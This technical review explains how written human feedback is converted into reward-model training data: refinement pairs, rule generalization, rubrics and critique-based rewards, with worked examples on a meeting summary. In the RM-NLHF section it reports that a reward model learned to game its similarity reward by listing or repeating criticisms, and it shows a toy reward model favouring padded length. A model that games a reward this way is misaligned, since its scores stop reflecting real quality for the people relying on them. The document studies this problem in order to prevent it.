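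Much of the improvement came from the rewriting model itself rather than from the comments. Refinements written without a comment beat the originals 59% of the time. Adding the comment raised this to 64%, and selection raised it to 69%.

For the meeting summary, the rewriting model might produce: "The team deferred the budget. Priya owns the website and Tom owns the survey, both due on Friday. The team will discuss hiring later." The comment did not include the task owners' names, so the model needs the meeting transcript to identify them. Without it, the model may invent names, and the pair would train the reward model to score a summary with invented names above one with no names.

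The pair records the location only indirectly, because the two texts differ where the model made its changes. It records the reason only as the change from "approved" to "deferred", without showing that the transcript settles which is correct. Severity is lost because one pair covers both faults, and a pair that fixes a comma would have the same label as one that fixes the budget. A reader's "I think" would also be lost, because the label is always certain. The pair doesn't show whether the request for owners applies to other meetings. It also doesn't record the praise for the length, and the refinement is ten words longer.

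### How much information a label can carry

People who favor written feedback often argue that a comparison gives a model very little information. A label with n possible values carries at most log₂ n bits, which it reaches when all the values are equally likely.

| Label | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Preference between two answers | 1 bit |
| Five-point rating | 2.32 bits |
| Three separate five-point ratings | 6.97 bits |
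| Ranking of nine answers | 18.5 bits |
| Balanced binary label that is wrong a quarter of the time | 0.19 bits |

A ranking of nine answers gives 36 preference pairs, which together carry 18.5 bits of information rather than 36 because many of the pairs follow from others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, the pair of A and C adds no information.

The last row takes account of mistakes. If each label has a probability e of being wrong, what remains is

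1 + e × log₂ e + (1 − e) × log₂(1 − e).

With e = 0.25 this is 1 − 0.5 − 0.31, or about 0.19 bits, so mistakes in a quarter of the labels remove most of the information. Real labels are probably a little better. In the 2023 summarization study, annotators agreed 70% of the time. If every comparison had one right answer and annotators made mistakes independently, each would be wrong about 18% of the time, which would leave 0.31 bits per label.

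The annotators' comments averaged 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a comment of that length could carry up to 340 bits, although most of those would encode wording choices that don't affect the meaning. The comment about the meeting still clearly contains more than one bit.

This count is correct for an ordinary comparison, where the two answers already exist and the reader adds only the label. It does not apply to a refinement pair, where the refinement is always the chosen answer and the label therefore carries no information. Any information the pair keeps from the comment is in the two texts, which can differ in any number of ways.

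*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) goes further by using no human comments. A language model writes one answer, and the method picks a label, "more preferred" or "less preferred", for a second answer that doesn't exist yet, so the label records nobody's judgment. The model then writes the second answer by improving or worsening the first on named aspects such as coverage and accuracy. On three datasets, reward models trained on these pairs were more accurate than ones trained on pairs of finished answers that a language model had compared.

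The cost is that the second answer is no longer typical of what the generator writes. Shen and colleagues express this as a weight on each pair,

Pr(second answer | prompt, first answer, label, instruction) / Pr(second answer | prompt).

If a model writes a certain bad summary with probability 0.03 when told to spoil a good one, and 0.01 otherwise, that summary appears in the training data three times as often as it should. The researchers argue that this distortion does less harm than wrong labels. But their derivation leaves out the probability that people would agree with the label, so it does not cover cases where the model tries to improve an answer and makes it worse.

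### What a refinement pair teaches

Stephan and colleagues work out what a reward model learns from pairs in which the chosen answer always comes from one source and the rejected answer from another. The data fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with the reward

r(x, y) = ln( π_revised(y|x) / π_original(y|x) ).

Here π_revised is the probability that the revising process produces an answer, and π_original is the probability that the original generator does. If these probabilities are 0.06 and 0.02 for a summary, its reward is ln 3, or about 1.1. The formula assumes independent draws from the two sources, so it is an approximation when one text is an edit of the other. Under this formula, the reward model learns to recognize revised text by any features that distinguish it, of which the comment's content is only one.

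The longer refinement of the meeting summary shows the problem. Take a very simple reward model that adds up three features, each multiplied by a weight: whether the budget decision is right (1 or 0), whether the summary names the owners (1 or 0), and its length in tens of words. All the weights start at zero. The refinement exceeds the original by exactly 1 on every feature, so the Bradley-Terry loss pushes all three weights up equally. After one training step of size 1, each weight is 0.5 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.20. The trained model gives these scores:

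| Summary | Right budget decision | Names owners | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | No | 14 | 0.7 |
| Refinement | Yes | Yes | 24 | 2.2 |
| Refinement without the sentence on hiring | Yes | Yes | 18 | 1.9 |
| Original, padded to 50 words | No | No | 50 | 2.5 |

The padded summary gets the higher score, even though it repeats both faults and the reader had praised the original length. Real reward models have far more than three features, but any feature that differs between the two texts can still produce the score difference that lowers the loss.

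Adding more pairs helps only if the accidental differences vary. If half the refinements were shorter than their originals, the effects on the length weight would tend to cancel. But when most comments ask for missing information, most refinements are likely to be longer, and extra pairs train the reward model more strongly to wrongly favor length. In the 2023 study, the annotators' own summaries averaged 41 tokens and the model's originals 29, so better summaries did tend to be longer there. To limit accidental differences, a developer could make a separate pair for each point in the comment, for instance by changing only "approved" to "deferred", which leaves the reward model little else to learn from.

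Training a generator on the result can magnify these accidents. When the original generator is also the reference model, the best policy under this reward is proportional to

π_original(y|x) × ( π_revised(y|x) / π_original(y|x) )^(1/β).

With β = 1, the policy writes exactly as the revising process would, but without a comment. With β = 0.1, it raises every ratio to the tenth power. If revision makes a long summary 1.5 times as likely, the policy multiplies that summary's probability by about 58, before rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1.

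### Generalizing the comment into a rule

A refinement pair covers one summary of one meeting, but the request to name task owners may have been meant for every meeting summary. *RLVF* starts from feedback that is general but applies only in some situations, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." The aim is to change the model's behavior only in those situations.

The method, called C3PO, uses GPT-4 to list categories of prompts where the feedback could matter. For each category GPT-4 writes some prompts to which the feedback applies (in-scope) and others that only look related (near-scope). A third set, of unrelated prompts (out-of-scope), comes from an existing dataset. The model under training answers all of them, and then revises its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. Each in-scope prompt gives a preference pair, with the revised answer chosen and the first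 answer rejected. For the other prompts, the method keeps the model's original answers as examples of behavior to preserve. Training minimizes

loss = L_DPO(in-scope pairs) + λ₁ × L_text(out-of-scope answers) + λ₂ × L_text(near-scope answers),

where L_DPO is the DPO loss, L_text is the ordinary next-token loss, and the two constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training protects the old behavior.

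For the meeting comment, the rule might be "In meeting summaries, name the person responsible for each task." An in-scope prompt would be a request to summarize a project call. A near-scope prompt might be a request to summarize an article about how teams divide work, which has no task owners to name. An out-of-scope prompt might be a question about how vaccines work.

This treatment does not work for the correction about the budget, because the correction was true of only one meeting. A converting model could generalize it to "Report decisions accurately", which is too vague to change much, or to a rule about deferred budgets, which would be wrong for the next meeting. If the model dropped the point instead, the rule would leave out the most serious fault in the summary and keep the request about names.

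Stephan and colleagues tested 100 pieces of feedback, half written by the researchers and half by GPT-4, and measured how widely the adapted model applied each one. For every test prompt, GPT-4 compared the adapted model's answer with the original model's. It gave 1 if only the new answer followed the feedback, 0 if both followed it equally, and −1 if only the old answer followed it, and it could also give values in between. The in-scope score S_in is the average over prompts where the feedback applies. The out-of-scope score S_out is the average absolute value over the near-scope and unrelated prompts, where any change is unwanted. The overall score is (S_in + 1 − S_out) / 2.

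| Method | S_in (higher is better) | S_out (lower is better) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback placed in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| The same, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Imitating the revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| The same, plus examples of behavior to preserve | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO on the in-scope pairs alone | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
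| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

DPO on the in-scope pairs alone did worse than a model that ignored the feedback and never changed its answers, which would score 0 on both measures and 0.5 overall. The in-scope pairs show what to do when the feedback applies but include no cases where it doesn't. However, the imbalance between DPO's two scores is partly due to how they are calculated. A gain of 0.5 on one prompt and a loss of 0.5 on another cancel in S_in but add up in S_out, so a model that had merely become erratic would also appear to overgeneralize. C3PO used the same pairs but added examples of behavior to preserve, which cut S_out from 0.517 to 0.150, a drop that is hard to attribute to how S_out is calculated.

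C3PO trains a generator, and its method for limiting where a rule applies does not transfer directly to a separate reward model. A near-scope example has only one answer, and the Bradley-Terry loss requires two to compare. A developer would need to create a second answer, such as an article summary that assigns made-up owners to tasks, and mark it as rejected.

Of the four conversions, only this one makes scope the main subject of the data. But GPT-4 decides where the feedback stops applying, and the person who gave the feedback never sees the prompts. The data omits the location of the original fault, and it omits the person's reason for the request unless the rule happens to include it. It preserves severity and doubt no better than an ordinary refinement pair does, since a firm policy and a tentative suggestion would both produce hundreds of examples labeled with the same certainty.

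### Turning the comment into a rubric

The last conversion splits the comment into criteria that a judge can check one at a time. The reward can then be a weighted sum of the judge's scores, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines it. The comment about the meeting might become:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says that the team deferred the budget | 4 |
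| Names an owner for each task | 3 |
| Has no more than 25 words | 1 |

Under the rubric, the original summary gets 1 point out of 8 and the refinement gets all 8. The summary padded to 50 words, which scored highest after training on the refinement pair, gets 0. A rubric specifies which differences matter, so a summary cannot gain points for length by accident. A rubric can also record praise, which a refinement pair cannot.

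The weights come from the converting model alone, since the reader did not rank either fault above the other. A pass-or-fail criterion also cannot record the reader's doubt, so if the reader had written "I think the budget was deferred", the model would probably have produced the same criterion. The conversion also loses which exact sentence was at fault, unless a criterion mentions it.

More is lost when the judge's verdicts become a single number, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out. In the meeting example, a 40-word summary with the right budget decision and no owners gets 4 points. So does a short one with the wrong decision and all the owners. Yazdani and colleagues treat the verdicts instead as evidence about a single underlying quality, in the way that test designers estimate a student's ability from answers to questions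 of varying difficulty. In the standard form of such a model, an answer of quality q meets a criterion with probability

σ( a × (q − d) ),

where d is the criterion's difficulty and a, its discrimination, is how sharply it separates good answers from bad. If d is 0 and a is 2, an answer of quality 1 meets the criterion 88% of the time and one of quality −1 meets it 12% of the time. If a is 0.2, the figures are 55% and 45%, and the verdict is barely worth having. A network predicts both numbers from the prompt and the text of the criterion. The method assumes that better answers are more likely to meet every criterion, which may not hold when criteria conflict, as naming owners and keeping a summary short can do.

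*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares adding up separate verdicts on each criterion with having the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall score. The single score lets the judge weigh the criteria against each other, but it doesn't show how the judge weighed them.

A rubric also has to be specific enough to preserve the comment. *ActReview* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews of research papers, gives the example of a criterion that rewards a review for recommending "additional experiments". That criterion cannot distinguish a review that asks for the experiment the paper lacks from one that asks for any experiment. *ActReview* therefore builds each rubric for a particular case, using reference reviews and several of the model's attempts. "Reports decisions accurately" would be too vague for meeting summaries in the same way. But making a criterion more specific usually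 makes it less reusable. For example, "says that the team deferred the budget" only works for the summary of one meeting.

In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) try to derive criteria from large collections of comments attached to particular passages. Each criterion has at least four parts: when it applies, what concern to raise, where it stops applying, and example passages with their comments. A criterion about task owners, for example, might apply when a sentence assigns unfinished work, but not when the whole team shares the task. This format preserves much more of a comment's scope than a bare checklist item does.

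To find such criteria, a language model drafts a rubric from the comments in a training set. A second model uses the rubric to predict what the reviewer wrote about each passage, and a judge scores the match from 0 to 10. The rubric is then revised using a list of the mismatches and the criteria that produced each one. Across nine tasks, the average score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 after revision.

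Most of this gain comes from seven tasks in which a language model had written the comments from a known rubric, so there was a rubric to recover. In the cybersecurity task, the score rose from 1.18 to 7.43. In the two tasks with naturally occurring comments, the score rose from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays and from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals. The research proposal results varied by about half a point between runs. Real reviewers' criteria may be less consistent than an artificial rubric, or their reasons may depend on details of the document.

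Rubrics can also mislead a judge. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write a rubric for each prompt in RewardBench 2 and then use it to judge the answers. Accuracy fell from 57.0% to 50.6%. With the larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it barely changed, from 68.3% to 68.7%. In a sample of the smaller model's failures, 34% involved missing criteria and 24% involved rigid or irrelevant ones. The researchers attribute this mainly to writing the rubric before seeing any answers. A rubric based on a reader's comment should have less of this problem, because the reader has seen at least one answer and said what was wrong with it.

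Their other objection, which also applies to rubrics made from comments, is that a judge usually applies each item on a list separately and unconditionally. Rules such as "name the owners, unless the meeting assigned no tasks" or "check the decisions before anything else" are therefore hard to express in a list. Yue and colleagues replace the list with a page of instructions for a whole subject area, which can include conditional rules and an order of steps. These instructions, developed from 100 labeled cases per area, raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy to 70.5%.

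*EnGRICH* uses rubrics to check the critiques that a generative reward model writes. Such a model compares two answers, so it can pick the right one half the time by guessing, and training on the verdict alone then rewards poor critiques. Li and colleagues had a language model turn human critiques into lists of key points, and trained a rubric writer to produce similar lists for new pairs of answers. A second model, the verifier, labels each key point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique. If these labels occur m, u and e times, the critique's score is

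q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

Suppose the key points about the meeting summary are that its length is good, it gets the budget decision wrong, and it leaves out the owners. A critique that only praises the length has one match and two missing points, so it scores 0.5. One that also wrongly confirms that the team approved the budget has one match, one missing point and one incorrect point, so it scores 0.4. A false statement therefore lowers the score more than leaving the point out. The reward model gets no reward for picking the wrong answer and 1 + λq for picking the right one, where q is the critique's score and λ sets how much it counts.

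The score q has the same weakness as any other single number, but EnGRICH also uses the key points in a second way. When every judgment in a group picks the wrong answer, all the rewards are zero and GRPO gets no training signal. EnGRICH then shows the reward model the key points it missed or got wrong, without revealing which answer is better, and has it try again. The reasons in the human critiques can therefore reach the reward model as text.

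Only 12,000 of the 60,000 training examples had human critiques, and the rubric writer had to extend what it learned from them to the rest. Another language model, Qwen3.7-Max, extracted the key points from those critiques, so any misreading became part of the standard used in later steps. Li and colleagues report that EnGRICH did better than RC-GRPO and RM-NLHF on seven sets of tests. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of key points over a similarity score, because EnGRICH also adds the second attempts, and RC-GRPO could use only the examples with human critiques.

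## Experiments on what the conversion loses and costs

If the reasons missing from preference pairs matter, a reward model that learns from them should judge better than one trained only on preference labels. Several groups have tested this, and most found a gain, though their headline figures often overstate it.

### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a generative reward model only for its verdict, so it also rewards poor critiques that lead to the right verdict by luck.

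Suppose 40% of a model's critiques are sound and lead to the right verdict 95% of the time. The other 60% are flawed and lead to the right verdict 55% of the time. Out of 100 judgments, 38 are right with a sound critique and 33 are right with a flawed one. If training rewards every critique that leads to the right verdict, it rewards 71 critiques, of which 46% are flawed.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model's verdict matches the human label but its critique is flawed. It used HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which people compared two answers and wrote critiques. Among the matching verdicts, the critique was flawed in 26.10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reward model. On math problems, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning,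 because there are so many possible answers that a faulty solution rarely reaches the right one.

"Flawed" here means that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the critique not similar enough to the human one. Gemini therefore graded its own critiques along with the others, which may have improved its score. If it misjudged 8% of flawed critiques and 8% of sound ones, the true rates would be about 22% for Gemini and 43% for RM-R1. A larger uncertainty than grading errors is whether a critique that differs from the human one is really flawed.

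### Rewarding the critique as well as the verdict

Wang and colleagues' method, RM-NLHF, trains a generative reward model with GRPO and gives each judgment the reward

- −1 if the output has an invalid format,
- 0 if the verdict is wrong,
- 1 + λ × s if the verdict is right.

Here s is 1 if the critique resembles the human critique and 0 otherwise, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. A critique gets no reward if its verdict is wrong, because the researchers found that wrong verdicts almost always come with flawed critiques.

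To compute s, GPT-5 mini extracts the core points from both critiques and leaves out minor complaints. Precision is the share of the model's points that the person also made, and recall is the share of the person's points that the model made. The two combine into

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and s is 1 if F1 is above 0.5. Suppose the person's core points about the meeting summary are the wrong budget decision and the missing owners. Four possible critiques would score as follows.

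| Core points in the model's critique | Precision | Recall | F1 | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong budget decision; missing owners | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong budget decision | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Wrong budget decision; too short | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Too short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cutoff discards much of the information from the comparison. A critique that misses the owners gets as much reward as a complete one, and a critique that catches the budget error but adds a complaint gets no more reward than one that catches nothing.

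RM-NLHF also converts written feedback into a single bit, but it does so separately for each critique the model writes during training. A preference label only shows whether a verdict is right, but a human critique can also be used to distinguish between model critiques that reach the right verdict.

The extra reward for sound critiques changes the advantages that GRPO calculates. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the model writes four judgments of one pair. One is right with a sound critique, two are right with flawed critiques and one is wrong. Rewarding only the verdict gives all three right judgments an advantage of 0.58. With the extra reward, the one with the sound critique gets 1.15 and the two with flawed critiques get 0.23 each. If all four verdicts are right and only one critique is sound, rewarding only the verdict gives no training signal. RM-NLHF gives the judgment with the sound critique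 1.73 and the other three −0.58, so training makes right verdicts with flawed critiques less likely.

The model also learned to exploit the similarity score. When the researchers rewarded recall alone, it learned to list as many criticisms as possible, and its benchmark results got worse. When they rewarded F1 and trained for a long time, it began to repeat the same criticism, which raised the reward for critiques while its verdicts became less accurate. The researchers then instructed GPT-5 mini to check for repetition first.

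### How reliable the similarity score is

Wang and colleagues chose their similarity score by testing several options on 49 critiques from HelpSteer3 that they had hand-labeled as correct or incorrect. The table shows how often each option agreed with their labels.

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges the critique directly, without a human critique | 73.5% | 49.0% | 26.5% |
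| F1 on all points | 85.7% | 77.6% | 75.5% |
| F1 on core points | 91.8% | 85.7% | 73.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro judged critiques much better when it had a human critique to compare them against. This is some of the most direct evidence that written feedback contains information that even a capable model would otherwise lack.

The sample is too small to measure the chosen method's accuracy precisely. GPT-5 mini with core points agreed with 42 of the 49 labels, which is consistent with a true accuracy of about 73% to 93%. The sample may also have contained mostly incorrect critiques. GPT-4o mini's scores under the two methods, 26.5% and 73.5%, add up to exactly 100%. This would happen if 36 of the 49 critiques were incorrect and the model called every critique correct under one method and incorrect under the other. In that case, a method that rejected every critique would score 73.5%, and GPT-5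 mini would have judged six more critiques correctly than that method.

RM-NLHF also takes the human critique as the standard, but people miss flaws, as Saunders and colleagues found. If the model's critique includes a real flaw that the annotator missed, the critique's precision falls and the model may lose its reward. The training therefore teaches the model to mention what annotators tend to mention, which is useful until the model can find flaws they miss. Wang and colleagues raise a related concern, that critiques from HelpSteer3's annotators may not suit people from other regions or cultures.

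### Making scarce critiques go further

Most preference datasets contain no critiques. Wang and colleagues used roughly 164,000 pairs in their main experiments, of which about 36,000 (22%) came from HelpSteer3 and had human critiques. They trained a second network, MetaRM, to predict the reward for the rest.

MetaRM is a copy of the reward model with a head that outputs one number. It takes the prompt, both answers and the model's critique, and learns to predict the reward that a comparison with the human critique would have given. At every training step, the researchers first update MetaRM on fresh critiques of HelpSteer3 pairs, then use it to score critiques of the other pairs. The preference label still determines whether a judgment gets any reward, and MetaRM determines only the size of the bonus.

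MetaRM scores each pair without a human comment on that pair. Its scores can therefore reflect only general patterns in which kinds of criticism people consider important, not a particular reader's concern about, for example, the budget. In the main experiments, the written feedback influenced almost four fifths of the pairs only through these general patterns.

Wang and colleagues tested how well this works by hiding the critiques for half of HelpSteer3. They trained with different rewards on that half and always used the human critiques for the other half. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks after training.

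| Reward on the half without critiques | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| Verdict plus a fixed MetaRM | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| Verdict plus an updated MetaRM | 55.5% | 63.6% |
| Updated MetaRM alone, ignoring the label | 55.8% | 61.4% |

The researchers report that using the updated MetaRM worked about as well as having human critiques for every pair. Using critiques for half the pairs and only verdicts for the rest worked worse than ignoring the critiques. They attribute this to conflicting signals, which is plausible because training then discourages lucky guesses on some pairs and encourages them on others. A developer who adds a few written comments to a large set of plain labels may get no benefit, or even do harm, without something like MetaRM to cover the pairs that lack comments.

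The last row suggests that the text works best when added to the label. Without the label, results were slightly better for one model and clearly worse for the other, whose accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 52.0% to 35.6%.

### How much the critiques improved judging

The fairest test of RM-NLHF compares it with a model trained with the same data and settings but rewarded only for its verdicts. Both models in the table started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

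| Benchmark | Verdicts only | Verdicts and critiques |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 (general requests) | 71.3% | 73.8% |
| RewardBench 2 (facts, math, safety and others) | 54.4% | 57.6% |
| SCAN-HPD (mixed tasks) | 67.1% | 68.2% |
| HREF (following instructions) | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| LitBench (creative writing) | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| WQ-LMArena (general writing) | 53.1% | 54.2% |
| WPB (writing preferences) | 53.3% | 55.2% |
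| Average | 61.6% | 63.4% |

The gain is 1.9 points on average before rounding. Wang and colleagues report an average of 64.8% for the full method, which would make the gain 3.2 points, but their seven scores do not average to that figure. With the corrected average, withholding the bonus from wrong verdicts adds 0.6 points rather than 2.0, and training MetaRM only on HelpSteer3 instead of on all the data makes practically no difference.

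Improvement on all seven benchmarks is stronger evidence against chance than the average alone, although several of the differences are small. However, most of RM-NLHF's lead over other groups' models comes from something other than the critiques. RM-R1, which started from the same base model and used verdict-only rewards, averaged 57.6%. The researchers' own verdict-only model scored four points higher, presumably because of different training data and settings. At 32 billion parameters, RM-NLHF reached 73.0%, compared with 70.4% for RM-R1, but without a matching verdict-only model, the critiques' contribution to that lead is unknown.

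The benefits looked larger when Wang and colleagues used each of the two 7B reward models to train a generator for 100 steps. Four other language models compared the generators' answers to difficult requests. On average, they chose the answer from the generator trained with RM-NLHF 52.3% of the time and the other answer 39.4% of the time, and the rest were ties. The RM-NLHF generator's answers were also shorter, so length does not explain the result.

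When the reward models picked the best of eight attempts at programming problems, RM-NLHF raised the share solved from 77.1% to 86.0%. The verdict-only model lowered it to 75.0%, slightly worse than picking at random. On math problems the two models were much closer, at 67.6% and 66.0%. This pattern fits the idea that a verdict-only model can learn to favor features that usually accompany a good answer, such as apparent thoroughness, without checking whether the program works.

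RM-NLHF's critiques also had a more varied vocabulary, with 4,436 different adjectives and verbs on HelpSteer3's validation set, compared with 1,633 for the verdict-only model. RM-NLHF used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, while the verdict-only model relied on general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear". Some of this difference may be imitation of how annotators write, since training rewarded critiques that resembled theirs, but general praise would rarely match the core points of a human critique.

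### Reward models that read critiques

RM-NLHF uses text to determine what to reward. Another approach gives the text to the reward model as input before it scores an answer.

In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had a language model write a short critique of each answer in 5,000 preference pairs. They attached each critique to its answer and trained an ordinary reward model, with a linear head and the Bradley-Terry loss, on the combined text. They kept the human labels unchanged. At test time, the same language model critiqued the new answers.

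The table shows the plain average of the four categories in RewardBench. Each column uses critiques from a different model.

| Starting network | No critiques | LLaMA 2 7B Chat | Command R+ | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B, pretrained only | 49.7% | 47.0% | 54.7% | 58.0% |
| Command 35B, pretrained only | 56.5% | 57.3% | 61.4% | 68.0% |
| Command R 35B, already trained on preferences | 69.5% | 61.2% | 61.1% | 70.4% |

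Good critiques helped the two networks with no earlier preference training, but poor critiques can make a network score lower than it would with none. For the network that had already learned from many preferences, critiques from five of the six writers lowered the average score, and those from GPT-4 Turbo raised it by less than a point.

Ye and colleagues estimate that one preference pair with high-quality critiques is worth about 40 ordinary pairs. The figure comes from a single comparison, in which 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques beat 200,000 pairs without any. Each pair with critiques from Command R+ was worth about 18 ordinary pairs, and each pair with critiques from the smaller Command R was worth about 12. Each pair has two critiques, so each critique is worth half as much.

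The estimate also depends on a weak baseline. With 5,000 pairs, the ordinary reward model built on Command 35B got 25% right on simple chat, below the 50% expected from guessing. More training data raised its chat accuracy to about 91%. That improvement alone would raise the ordinary model's unweighted average over the four categories from 56.5% to 73.0%, above the 68.0% for the model with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques. The estimate of 40 therefore holds only if chat counts for less in the average.

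Another problem is that the model writing the critiques may already be able to tell which answer is better, in which case the reward model only repeats its judgment. To test this, the researchers asked Command R+ to rate each answer from 0 to 10 and counted how often the better answer got the higher rating. On reasoning problems this happened only 7% of the time, much less often than the reward models given its critiques picked the better answer. But random guessing would be right half the time, so Command R+ must have given most of these pairs equal ratings, which counted as failures. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether Command R+ could tell which answer was better.

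A more useful comparison is the 86.0% that the same GPT-4 version scores when it judges RewardBench directly, as listed in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). There, GPT-4 saw both answers together, whereas Ye's critiques cover one answer at a time. Even so, the reward models that read GPT-4's critiques recovered only part of what GPT-4 could tell about the answers.

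Yu and colleagues' method, Critic-RM, does not use knowledge from a stronger model. Llama 3.1 70B writes ten critiques of every answer, each with a rating from 1 to 10. The researchers keep a preference pair only if the chosen answer has the higher average rating. The same model then either summarizes the critiques or ranks them and keeps the best two. The researchers train the model first to write these critiques and then to score each answer together with its critiques. To judge a new answer, the model writes a critique and then outputs a score through a linear head.

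| Reward model, all built on Llama 3.1 70B | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Score only | 86.4% |
| Reads critiques, as in Ye's method | 87.3% |
| Critic-RM with summarized critiques | 89.6% |
| Critic-RM with ranked critiques | 90.5% |
| Critic-RM with ranked critiques, averaging 32 per answer | 91.0% |

The paper's summary gives an improvement of 3.7% to 7.3%. These are relative gains over two different baselines, and the larger ones are over a 405-billion-parameter Llama model used as a judge without special training. The gain over an ordinary reward model trained on the same data was about three to four points. More than half of that gain came from safety, where accuracy rose from 83.8% to about 94%. Accuracy on simple chat fell slightly from 98.3%.

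Critic-RM also did better than the ordinary reward model on three other test sets, and it needed only a tenth of the labeled data to match the result the ordinary model got on RewardBench with all of it. The same network wrote the critiques, so they added no outside knowledge. The gain presumably comes from the network's ability to write, which an ordinary reward model doesn't use, and from the extra computation on each answer.

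Neither Ye's nor Yu's critiques came from people, so these experiments do not measure what happens to human comments. They do show that training a network to output only a score makes little use of its ability to write explanations, and that an explanation helps only when it is good. Yu and colleagues got poor results when they skipped their filtering step.

### Comments in place of comparisons

Measuring how useful a comment is ideally requires a task where the right reward is known, so that every label made from a comment can be checked. In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) set up such a task with 26 volunteers. An agent moved through a grid for ten steps, trying to follow a path that only the volunteers could see. The grid also contained landmarks such as a clock and a couch.

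In one version, volunteers watched an attempt and commented on it, with comments such as "Go above the clock and then through the toilet." GPT-4o translated each comment into good or bad labels for individual squares, and the agent updated its estimate of the reward and tried again. In other versions, volunteers chose the better of two attempts, or wrote comments that a program reduced to one score for how positive they sounded. Each version ran about 50 times, with four rounds of feedback per run.

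The researchers also simulated perfect feedback to isolate the loss from reducing detailed feedback to one number. They gave the agent either the exact total for each attempt or the exact value of every square it had visited. After four rounds, the agent with the detailed feedback made less than half as many errors as the one given only totals.

| Feedback | Agents that followed the path exactly after four rounds |
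|---|---|
| Exact total for each attempt (simulated) | 0% |
| Exact value for each square visited (simulated) | 25.0% |
| Choice between two attempts | 0% |
| Comments reduced to a sentiment score | 0% |
| Comments translated square by square, no writing instructions | 0% |
| Comments translated square by square, with writing instructions | 25.5% |

Location seems to be the information that matters most. Comments that kept it did as well as perfect feedback on each square, while a single number for the whole attempt never led to a perfect path, even when the number was exactly right. Comments can also describe places the agent has not been, which is another advantage. After one round, agents that learned from comments with writing instructions made fewer errors than agents with exact feedback on the squares they had visited.

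But the result depended on telling volunteers how to write their comments. Without instructions, they wrote comments like "follow the gray path until you reach the star", which GPT-4o could not interpret because it could not see the path or the star. These comments were only about as useful as comparisons. The instructions told volunteers not to mention earlier attempts, not to give directions such as "turn right", and to name positions relative to the furniture. The resulting comments were not entirely free-form, because the volunteers had done part of the conversion themselves.

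Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also ran experiments with a simulated robot arm and a Rubik's cube. With ten comments, the agent learned to make an orange X on the front of the cube. With ten comparisons, it made no meaningful progress, and an agent trained on an exact score got stuck with three of the five squares right. A person could write that the top right corner should be orange, but could not convey that by choosing between two failed attempts.

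A grid with a hidden path suits this method unusually well because every square is either right or wrong, and a comment that names a square fully settles which it is. Essays don't divide into parts that can be judged this way, and the researchers leave language models to future work.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, by Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), compares a wider range of feedback, but all of it simulated. The researchers took ten control tasks, such as making a simulated robot walk or a car merge into traffic, and used the known reward to produce six types of feedback:

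- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two attempts
- demonstrations of expert behavior
- corrections, in which an expert redoes part of an attempt
- descriptions, which give a value to a group of similar situations
- comparisons of two such groups

Other feedback types matched or beat comparisons across the tasks, and the two based on groups of situations generally did best. When the researchers added errors, descriptions also held up better than ratings and comparisons. Despite the name, a description here is a number and contains no words, so the study compares fixed formats. Its main lesson for written feedback is that developers who have to convert comments don't need to turn them into comparisons.

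Its results on corrections are also relevant to refinement pairs, which likewise mark an improved version as better than the original. Reward models trained on corrections or demonstrations agreed less with the true reward than most of the others did. Metz and colleagues attribute this to their dependence on how the expert behaves. A reward model trained on refinements similarly learns to recognize the reviser's habits. Some of these correction and demonstration models still produced good agents. Agreement with the true reward poorly predicted how well the trained agents performed, so every benchmark average in this section calls for caution.

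Averaging the scores of the reward models for all six feedback types matched the best single type on one task but did no better than the average type on another. Collecting several kinds of feedback therefore does not guarantee a better reward model.

### What written feedback costs

Explaining a choice takes more of the annotator's time. Suppose someone needs two and a half minutes to read two answers and ten seconds to choose between them. Writing a 30-word explanation at 30 words a minute adds one more minute, or 38%. On these invented figures, an explained pair would have to be worth about 1.4 plain ones to justify the extra time. Ye's estimates of 12 to 40 are well above that, but they are for critiques by language models, with few training pairs and a weak starting network.

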